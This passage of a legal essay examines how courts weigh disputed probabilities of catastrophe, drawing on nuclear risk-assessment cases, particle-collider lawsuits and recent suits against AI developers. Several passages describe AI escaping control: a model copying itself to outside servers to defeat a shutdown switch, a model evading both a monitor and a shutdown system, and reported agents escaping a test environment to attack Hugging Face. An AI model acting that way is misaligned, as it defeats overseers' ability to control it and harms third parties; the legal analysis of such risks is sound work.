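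The scenarios would help a court most by describing how a catastrophe could unfold and what might stop it. For example, if a model copies itself to outside servers before anyone notices, a shutdown switch in the developer's own data center would no longer stop it. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters can't price a vague fear until it is spelled out as a specific chain of events. But the underwriters would have no record of similar losses, so their probabilities could differ as widely as those of the five experts.

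## How courts have reviewed risk calculations for nuclear power plants

Like underwriters pricing an AI catastrophe, nuclear engineers once had few serious accidents to study. They instead calculated the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. From the 1970s on, American judges had to decide how far a regulator could rely on low estimates of the risk. The regulator mostly won when it said a risk was very small, but it lost two important cases in which it had failed to analyze a precaution or a threat properly.

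### An event tree

An event tree starts with a failure and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years on average. When the pipe breaks, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and the core melts. When the core melts, the containment building fails to hold in the radioactivity 1 time in 10.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Chance per year |
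|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | The core stays intact | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | The core melts but little escapes | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Fails | Fails | Major release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million |

The last figure is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10. Engineers similarly estimate the 1 in 100 for the cooling system from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. They then repeat this calculation for every other way an accident could start and add up the results.

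The tree also shows how much a precaution would reduce the risk. A backup pump that cut the chance of cooling failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower the chance of a major release from 1 in 1 million a year to 1 in 10 million. The difference, 9 in 10 million a year, is the marginal risk reduction used in the Hand formula.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes account of what has already gone wrong. Suppose one pipe break in ten comes from an earthquake that also wrecks the emergency cooling, including any backup pump. Cooling then fails in about 11% of pipe breaks, and the chance of a major release rises to about 1 in 92,000 a year. The backup pump removes slightly less risk than before (8.1 in 10 million) because it is useless in an earthquake. An analyst who left out earthquakes would therefore underestimate the total risk by a factor of 11 but overestimate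 the pump's benefit only slightly.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited the MIT engineering professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task mind-boggling. Rasmussen's team published its final report, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

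The study put the probability of the worst accidents well above what a 1957 AEC report had indicated. But its executive summary sounded reassuring. According to WISE International, an antinuclear group, it claimed that a person was more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor accident.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the study's figures were too high or too low. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists concluded in 1977 that they were probably too low for both the probability of accidents and their consequences. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the figures were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4.

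After a senior congressman complained about the summary, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty." That criticism would matter under the Hand formula even if the middle estimate was sound, because greater uncertainty usually raises the average.

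A history published by the NRC says that the Lewis group praised the study's methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the executive summary's "soothing tones." In a statement on January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. It also told its staff to use risk assessment with caution, which one official remembered as having "a chilling effect."

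Two months later an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and the accident involved both, which revived interest in the method. The accident was good evidence that the team had studied the right kinds of failure, but a single accident could not show that its probabilities were right.

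Risk assessment proved useful for finding weak points. In a 1985 policy statement, the NRC said that every assessment of an individual plant had found vulnerabilities specific to it, and that inexpensive changes to procedures or minor design changes had generally been enough to deal with them. The estimates of total risk were still open to dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant assessments assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

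### When a risk is too small to consider

The first important case began before Rasmussen's team had finished. Duke Power wanted to build two reactors 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. A local group argued that the AEC's environmental impact statement had not dealt properly with a "Class 9" accident, the most severe kind, in which the reactor's containment fails and exposes the radioactive core to the air.

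The AEC based its view of the probability on its 1957 report. Some of the experts the AEC consulted had refused to give a number because they thought any number would be meaningless. The others gave estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each large reactor. The report said nobody disagreed that the probability was exceedingly low. It also estimated that the worst accident, at a reactor about one-seventh the size of Duke's, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

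In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), the court upheld the license. Judge Markey wrote that the group was treating the size of the damage as if it were the risk, and that it had accused the Atomic Energy Commission of treating the probability as if it were the risk. He agreed with neither approach. Agencies had to consider both damage and probability, but a probability could be so low that the event was "almost totally unworthy of consideration."

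The experts' probability estimates differed by a factor of 10,000, but this did not trouble the court, probably because the expected loss was small on all of them. Counting only the $7 billion in property damage, it was between $7 and $70,000 a year. A measure that cost $1 million a year and protected only property would have cost more than it saved, whichever expert was right. In the worked case, however, the break-even probability falls in the middle of the experts' estimates, so the outcome depends on which estimate is used.

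*Carolina* is also weak authority for the estimates themselves, because the challengers did not dispute the finding of low probability or the method behind it. In *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the D.C. Circuit relied on *Carolina* even though better evidence pointed to a higher risk. Opponents of a Florida reactor had pointed out that the Reactor Safety Study found Class 9 accidents significantly more likely than the 1957 report had. The court replied that it had reaffirmed *Carolina* since the study came out and that the matter was settled, without asking whether the new probability was still low enough to ignore.

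That was in December 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident. After the accident, the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* announced a revised policy on how impact statements should treat such accidents.

### Diablo Canyon and the earthquake

In 1986 a court did the multiplication itself in a case about the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Pacific Gas and Electric had begun building the plant on the assumption that the nearest significant fault was at least 18 miles away, but oil exploration then revealed one within three miles. Engineers spent more than two million hours rechecking and modifying the design, but the NRC refused to consider how an earthquake might disrupt the emergency response to an accident at the plant. The group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged that refusal. A three-judge panel of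 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC in 1984, and the full court then agreed to rehear the question.

The NRC won by five votes to four. Judge Bork (1986), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, relied mainly on the agency's reading of its own rule on emergency planning, but also calculated how unlikely the feared coincidence was:

| Event | Chance |
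|---|---|
| Serious accident in a given year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Earthquake strong enough to count, in a given year | 1 in 275 |
| Both in a given year | 1 in 27.5 million |
| Both in the same year, at some time in the plant's 40-year life | 1 in 687,500 |
| Both in the same week, at some time in those 40 years | 1 in 35.75 million |

If the NRC had to hold hearings about something that improbable, Bork wrote, it would have to hold them about every speculative danger.

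Judge Wald, writing for the four dissenters, thought Bork had calculated the wrong probability. The NRC had adopted the emergency planning rule after Three Mile Island, on the assumption that a serious accident could happen despite every safeguard, so she reasoned that the relevant figure was the chance of an earthquake alone. Planners at Diablo Canyon had already studied a flood expected once in 100 years, and an earthquake expected once in 275 years was not much rarer. Wald quoted an NRC commissioner who had said the agency's probability arguments "are really arguments that we do not need any emergency planning."

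Wald also questioned whether the once-in-275-years earthquake was the right one to use, because the NRC had refused to hear evidence about how large an earthquake would have to be to block roads or cut off communications. The record suggested that smaller earthquakes were much more common, with 45 of magnitude 5 expected in the area over 50 years.

Wald had the better argument about the rule, since a plan for responding to accidents has to assume that one has happened. But Bork's multiplication of the two probabilities is closer to what the Hand formula requires. Money spent on planning for an earthquake during an accident helps only if the two coincide, so a court weighing that precaution would need the probability of both happening together.

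The weak point in Bork's figure is the assumption that the two events were unrelated. The NRC had found that the plant's design made it extremely unlikely that an earthquake would cause an accident, and the challengers did not contest this on appeal. But if just one such earthquake in 10,000 caused an accident, the chance of this happening during the plant's life would be about 1 in 69,000, which is 520 times Bork's final figure.

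Judges also disagreed about whether they were deciding questions of law or of engineering. Later in 1986, the Ninth Circuit held in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the NRC should have given the same group a hearing before letting the plant store more used fuel. Judge Wiggins dissented, accusing the majority of "presuming it has a better grasp of nuclear engineering than the NRC."

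### A risk set at zero

The Supreme Court's two main decisions on nuclear risk were about waste. A reactor produces radioactive material that people may have to keep isolated for hundreds of thousands of years. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel, for use in every licensing decision. The agency later said explicitly that waste buried in a permanent repository would have no environmental effect, which lawyers called the zero-release assumption.

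In the first case, the agency had held a public hearing on the table but had not let opponents cross-examine witnesses or demand documents, and an appeals court struck down the part of the rule about waste. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. Justice Rehnquist (1978) wrote that judges generally could not make agencies follow procedures that Congress had not required. He added that Congress had chosen to try nuclear energy, and that courts had only a limited role in reviewing how the agency went about it. The Court left open whether the evidence was good enough to support the rule.

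Courts took up that question again five years later. By then the NRC had admitted that water might get into a repository, dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface. But it kept its assumption of zero releases because it thought it would probably find a suitable site in a salt formation. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes a critic who read this as a promise of "no impact at all on the human race" for at least 250,000 years.

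The Court upheld the assumption by eight votes to none. Justice O'Connor (1983), in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, gave three reasons:

- The NRC had made the assumption only for licensing individual plants, and was studying waste disposal separately.
- The zero was one line in a table that was cautious overall. Another part of the table assumed that all the radioactive gases in the used fuel would escape before workers sealed the repository.
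- The NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science," where a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential."

Lawyers often quote the third reason, but the case tested the NRC's prediction less than that reason suggests. Nobody seriously disputed that a repository would probably contain the waste. The challengers objected that the NRC had kept the remaining uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions, where it might have changed the outcome. The Court answered that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainty, considered it for all plants at once, and reasonably decided that it was too small to change the result for any of them.

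The NRC said it had used the assumption that "the probabilities favor," which means it treated the most likely outcome as certain. A court using the Hand formula should not do this, because the formula requires the average loss. However, the NRC's staff had modeled leaks and found that the consequences would be small, so the average loss may have been close to zero.

Offsetting a low figure with a high one is also risky, because even if the table's total is reasonable, the individual figures would mislead a court that had to value one precaution. For example, a better seal on the repository would look worthless if the table listed zero leakage after sealing, no matter how much gas it listed as escaping before then.

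### When the agency leaves something out

The NRC did worse in court when challengers objected to a gap in its analysis. In the first of these cases, a citizens' group argued that the NRC had licensed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania without properly considering design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful. The Third Circuit agreed with the group on this point in 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*.

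*Limerick* is the closest of these cases to a negligence suit, because the dispute was about precautions that someone could have taken. But the group only had to show that the NRC should have considered them, not that any of them was worth its cost. The NRC's staff then evaluated further design features and reported finding no significant new information bearing on the license. A negligence plaintiff who proved that a developer had failed to consider a precaution would normally also have to prove that a careful developer would have adopted it after considering it.

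The second case arose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Mothers for Peace opposed a plan to store up to 140 casks of used fuel at Diablo Canyon. The NRC refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. It said an attack was too remote from the licensing decision, that nobody could quantify the risk, that the law no longer required a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

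The Ninth Circuit rejected all four reasons. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2006) treated the dispute as mainly a question of law, so the court deferred less to the agency than it would have on a technical finding. He pointed out that the NRC was reviewing security "top to bottom" against the same kind of attack it called remote and speculative. The agency had also required plants for decades to prepare for a hypothetical attack, specifying the number of attackers, their training and their weapons.

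In response to the claim that nobody could quantify the risk, Thomas wrote that "precise quantification" was "beside the point." An agency can study how attackers might strike, what would fail and how much radioactivity would escape, even if it doesn't know how likely an attack is. In 1983 the NRC itself had proposed using expert judgment to assess sabotage and other poorly understood causes of accidents, with the judgments expressed either as subjective probabilities or in words. Thomas also quoted a dissenting judge in *Limerick* who had found no law that let the NRC ignore a risk because it could not be quantified.

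These two victories might be harder to repeat after the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Seven County*, because a court could now more easily accept an agency's decision to leave a remote danger out of an impact statement.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer could still use Thomas's reasoning. If the company had spent heavily on preventing its model from escaping human control, or had written detailed plans for that event, it could not easily argue that the danger was too speculative to consider. Such spending would not show how large the danger was, though. Thomas could leave that question to the NRC, but a court hearing a negligence case could not, because it has to reach a verdict.

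### What carries over to AI

The nuclear cases mostly show that courts accept an agency's estimates of catastrophic risk, though a developer might cite them as proof that courts accept very low estimates. A judge who asks only whether the NRC was reasonable might uphold an estimate of 1 in 1 million, and would have upheld 1 in 100,000 if the agency had chosen that instead. A negligence court has no agency estimate to review, so it has to weigh the experts' evidence itself.

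A court would also have little reason to defer to an AI developer's own estimate. In *Carolina*, the challengers accused the AEC of bias because it was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The court accepted that this could create a conflict of interest but found no sign that it had affected the decision. An AI company has a more direct financial interest in a low estimate, and no law gives it the job of deciding what is safe. A plaintiff can also demand the company's documents and cross-examine its experts, which *Vermont Yankee* did not guarantee to opponents of a nuclear rule.

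*Carolina* also depended on expert agreement. The experts of 1957 gave very different probabilities for a major accident, but all thought one exceedingly unlikely. There is no similar consensus about AI catastrophe, so a judge could not dismiss the danger on the ground that experts agree it is negligible.

The method is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Weil's pathway-by-pathway calculation for punitive damages has the same basic form as a reactor assessment, but reactor engineers can look up how often a type of valve sticks. Any test results an AI developer has for a safeguard come from particular models under particular conditions, and the next model may behave differently.

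Failures of AI safeguards are also less likely to be independent. Suppose a monitor and a shutdown system each fail 1 time in 100 when evaluators test them separately. Multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But a model that can evade the monitor may also be unusually good at getting around the shutdown system. If it got around the shutdown system half the times it evaded the monitor, both safeguards would fail 1 time in 200, or 50 times as often. The earthquake in the event tree causes the same kind of error, but a capable model, unlike an earthquake, might look for weak points.

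Human mistakes are a problem in both nuclear power and AI. If reactor assessments were too optimistic about workers who followed written procedures in a heavily regulated industry, an AI assessment could easily be too optimistic about staff who are supposed to notice a warning and act on it within minutes.

Even so, a risk assessment could help a court with the most important part of the dispute. The plant studies were valuable mainly because engineers could use them to find where a cheap change would remove an unusual danger, and a court can learn where such changes are possible without trusting the estimate of total risk. If an AI developer's own event tree showed that one missing safeguard left several pathways to harm open, the plaintiff would have strong evidence about which precaution to allege, and the experts would have to explain how much difference the safeguard would have made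 on each pathway.

A developer that gives the court a single low probability without stating its uncertainty would be open to the Lewis group's criticism, as would a plaintiff's expert who gives a single high probability the same way.

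## Lawsuits to stop disputed catastrophes, from particle colliders to AI

Opponents of a nuclear plant could challenge a regulator's reasons for licensing it. People who feared that a particle collider in Europe would destroy the Earth had no American license to challenge, so they asked courts to stop it directly. Courts in the United States and Germany rejected their requests between 2008 and 2010 without deciding how likely the disaster was. Today, people who sue to stop AI development face some of the same obstacles.

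### The collider cases

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They said the collisions might turn the Earth into a "strangelet," a lump of an unusual kind of matter, or create a small black hole that swallowed the planet. They also said the collisions might form a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and set off a runaway reaction.

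The US government, which had helped pay for the machine, replied with a safety report from CERN, the European organization that runs it. The report found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the federal district court in Hawaii dismissed the case without choosing between these views. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an impact statement only for a "major Federal action," and Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the U.S. role in the collider did not qualify. The government had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had a nonvoting observer's seat on CERN's council. Gillmor accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate mattered to people other than physicists, but she wrote that Congress had not passed the Act to bring that debate into federal court.

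The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2010 for a different reason, which was that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court (the short ruling is reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). A plaintiff needs a "credible threat of harm," and the judges thought Wagner had only a speculative fear. They added that the United States did not control the collider and that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling for Wagner would not have affected the collider.

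According to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*, a German woman filed a constitutional complaint arguing that Germany, as a member of CERN, had to make CERN limit the collider's energy to a "harmless amount." Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010) found the complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court's finding that she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The court also cited the "overwhelming scientific opinion" that the experiments were safe.

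The German court came closer to examining the science than the American courts did, because it asked whether the complainant had explained how the harm could happen. The 1986 American environmental rule similarly required credible scientific support for an unlikely disaster without setting a minimum probability. But the German court could rely on a near-consensus, which a court hearing the five experts in the worked case would not have.

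### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a court had reached the science and accepted an expert's calculation that the risk was 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the court still shouldn't use 1 in a billion as the probability of disaster. That figure is the probability *if the expert's argument is sound*, and the argument might contain a mistake. The overall probability is

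(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk of disaster given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in a million. The total is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure. With the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

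A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Careful physicists make mistakes too. The designers of the American nuclear bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out an important reaction, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

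An earlier collider on Long Island is an even closer example. One analysis put its risk of producing dangerous strange matter below 1 in 500 million a year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it.

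Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this flaw and still concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year. The risk if a safety argument is flawed is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because a bad argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the risk from the LHC would be if its safety report were flawed.

### Why this does not condemn everything

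Any argument might be flawed, including the argument that it is safe to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

That reply works for pencils, but someone still has to decide which mechanisms are plausible. One way is to require a coherent account, as the German court did. In harder cases, the cancellation may also be only partial, since stopping a collider or an AI model could prevent a discovery that would have reduced some other danger. A court should then compare the net risks, as it would for any precaution that creates new risks.

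A second, independent argument for safety also lowers the estimated risk. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the part of the risk that comes from flaws falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. The main study of black holes at the LHC used this approach. It argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that any still able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

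In the worked case, the formula mostly affects the low estimates. Suppose the first expert's estimate of 1 in 10 million rests on an argument that may be flawed, and that the precaution would reduce the risk by 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. A 1% chance of a flaw raises the estimate to about 1 in 100,000, which still implies no breach. A 5% chance raises it to just over the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000. The fourth expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000 changes much less, falling only to about 1 in 1,050 if there is a 5% chance that this expert is wrong and the precaution is useless.

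A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore seriously weaken a very low estimate by finding a few flawed steps in it. But the lawyer would also need evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure, because the result depends equally on that figure and the chance of a flaw.

### Examining the experts instead of the physics

A judge who can't follow the physics may still be able to assess how much to trust the experts. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) suggests that courts can judge such cases on their merits by analyzing the potential for four problems: defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence.

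The theory behind reassurances that particle colliders were safe changed over time. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. After physicists suggested in 2001 that colliders might be used to study black holes, the reassurance became that the black holes would evaporate. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga later argued that a disaster could not be ruled out. A judge might take these changes as a sign of weak theory, but scientists also improve their arguments in response to objections, and the later argument from surviving stars depended less on untested theory.

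Ord and colleagues note that different versions of the strange matter analysis misstated the risk. The five years before anyone noticed the gap in the Long Island safety case might count as neglect. Bias is easy to suspect, since a CERN group wrote the LHC safety report and nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments. Johnson points out that every potential expert had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in not being killed by a black hole.

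These tests are most useful for estimating the chance that a safety argument is flawed, and much less useful for estimating how dangerous the activity would be if it is. An AI developer that assesses its own model would do badly on the test for bias, and there is no settled theory of advanced AI for a judge to examine. If the first expert worked for the developer, a judge using Johnson's tests might give that expert's estimate of 1 in 10 million little weight, but would still need a figure to replace it.

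### How likely the harm must be before anyone can sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a case about government surveillance, the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that a possible future injury is not enough. In 2024 the Court said that a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show a "sufficient likelihood" of future injury, which sounds easier to meet, but neither standard specifies a probability.

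If "certainly impending" is read literally, nobody would have standing under any of the five estimates in the worked case. Even the fifth expert's 1 in 100, which makes the precaution worth $100 billion, is far from certain. A developer could therefore be negligent under the Hand formula even though nobody had standing to sue in advance to make it take the precaution.

Catastrophes make this worse because they harm everyone at once. Suppose a pollutant gives each of 500,000 people an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of falling ill. The chance that at least one of them falls ill is about 92%, so a group that represents them all can say that some member will probably be hurt. If a catastrophe instead had a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting all of them at once, the expected number of victims would be the same, but the chance that anyone is hurt would be only 1 in 200,000.

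These rules decided the first stage of a suit against OpenAI. In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked the federal court in Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. The claims included negligent design and public nuisance. Hunt wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, that attempts to pass state legislation had failed and that the suit sought a pause, not a permanent ban.

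The court dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The judge quoted an earlier dismissal of a suit about AI's risks to humanity, in which the court had reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting." The judge emphasized words such as "could," "may" and "potential" in Hunt's predictions. Hunt also had not shown how the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. On that reasoning, a danger that threatens everyone equally is harder to sue over than one that threatens a few people.

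The judge also doubted that an order against OpenAI would help, because other companies with similar systems could keep operating in Hawaii. This is the argument that a rival would release anyway, applied to standing instead of breach. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though it was unclear how much new rules would reduce global warming. The judge replied that Congress had authorized that kind of challenge but not this one. A legislature could therefore make it easier to sue over AI risk by creating a similar right.

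The judge allowed Hunt to try again. By October 9, 2025, Hunt had filed an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction, and the court had ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

### The suit against five AI companies

A much larger case began on November 12, 2026. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the order would cover any system more capable than each company's best on the day of the filing, and would also bar AI from autonomously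 conducting research to build more capable AI.

The nonprofits seem to have avoided some of Hunt's problems. They sued in California state court, where the federal limits on standing do not apply, although the state has its own rules about who can sue. They say they have already had to divert resources from other work because of the companies' models. They also named five companies, which weakens the argument that a competitor would carry on, but developers outside the case, including those in China, still could.

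They claim that the companies violated California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. They can point to past events, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security evaluation. A judge could decide whether such conduct was unlawful without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

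A freeze on all more capable models is harder to justify by pointing to past hacking alone. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems credible but the claims about existential threats speculative, and thinks the complaint confuses not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* gives lawyers' answer as "Not So Fast," so they also seem doubtful about this kind of case.

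If the case does depend on probability, estimates of total risk would matter more than in the worked case. The freeze is meant to remove much of the danger from five leading developers, while the missing precaution in the worked case removes only a small part of the danger from one. The plaintiffs could cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly." They would still have to show how much of that risk the freeze would prevent. The freeze could also cost far more than $500 million in lost research, products and income.

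### The Stop AI prosecution

AI risk has also come up as a defense to criminal charges. On February 22, 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat in front of it. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial for misdemeanors that carried up to a year in jail.

Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defense also wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify. Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) reports that Altman was served with a subpoena on stage at a public event. The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn did not yet know whether the judge would allow the necessity defense, but hoped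 to subpoena Altman again if the judge did.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney's announcement, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, doesn't mention the necessity defense or expert evidence. The judge may have kept the defense from the jury, or the jurors may have heard it and rejected it.

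A judge who allowed the defense would have faced the same doubts about expert estimates as the judge in *Musk v. Altman*. But even a high estimate of the total risk might not have helped Kaufmyn much, because the defense depends on what the blockade could prevent. Blocking one company's door would probably have reduced the risk very little, if at all. The police had also told the protesters they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, which makes it hard to argue that they had to block the door.

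The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. The verdict is almost no evidence of how dangerous the jurors thought AI was.

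## Deciding breach without settling on one probability

The jurors who convicted the Stop AI protester did not have to say how dangerous AI is, and jurors in a negligence case may not have to either. Sometimes every credible estimate leads to the same verdict. In other cases a court can look for another basis for its decision, though that basis often depends indirectly on the probability.

### When every estimate gives the same answer

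The simplest approach is to calculate the break-even probability and check whether each credible estimate is above or below it. In the worked case, the $500 million precaution breaks even at 1 in 20,000, and the experts' estimates fall on both sides. If the same precaution had cost $500,000, it would break even at 1 in 20 million. Even the lowest of the five estimates, 1 in 10 million, is above that, so the developer would be in breach whichever expert is right.

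| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | Experts whose figures imply breach |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 20 million | All five |
| $5 million | 1 in 2 million | Four |
| $50 million | 1 in 200,000 | Three |
| $500 million | 1 in 20,000 | Two |
| $5 billion | 1 in 2,000 | Two |
| $50 billion | 1 in 200 | One |
| $500 billion | 1 in 20 | None |

The experts' disagreement affects the decision on breach only if the precaution costs between $1 million and $100 billion, their lowest and highest figures for the loss it would prevent. If it costs less than $1 million, a witness does not need to put a figure on the risk. Stuart Russell could not say how large the risk of extinction was, but someone in his position might be confident that a safeguard lowers it by more than 1 in 20 million.

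A low price isn't enough by itself, because the table holds the precaution's effectiveness constant as its price changes. If the $500,000 version were also a thousand times less effective, every expert's figure would fall a thousandfold along with the cost, and the experts would split as before. So the dispute stops mattering for precautions that are cheap relative to how much they reduce the risk. Cutting off a test environment's internet access or having someone follow up on alarms could easily qualify. Delaying a release for months or withholding a model usually won't, and those are the precautions people argue about most.

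The unanimity is also fragile. If the loss were $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the $500,000 precaution would break even at 1 in 2 million, and the first expert's estimate would no longer support breach. If a sixth expert said the precaution would do nothing, that opinion would imply no breach, however little the precaution cost. The court would then have to decide whether the opinion was credible, which is the kind of choice it was trying to avoid.

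The ordinary harms a precaution would prevent can sometimes be enough to decide breach. Suppose the $500 million precaution would also prevent an expected $450 million of routine hacking damage. The reduction in catastrophe risk then has to justify only the remaining $50 million, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 200,000. If the ordinary savings came to more than $500 million, the plaintiff could argue breach without relying on catastrophe risk.

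A recent state lawsuit illustrates how a plaintiff might show breach without settling on one probability of catastrophe. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state is suing under unfair competition and nuisance laws, not for negligence. But if the allegations are true, investigating those signs would probably have been worth the cost even if there were no risk of extinction.

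### What the developer itself has said

When the experts do disagree, the plaintiff may look for an estimate from the developer. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's own statements from the hearsay rule, because a party doesn't need the chance to cross-examine itself. A developer can't use this exemption to show the jury its own reassuring risk assessment, so it needs another route, such as calling the person who wrote the assessment.

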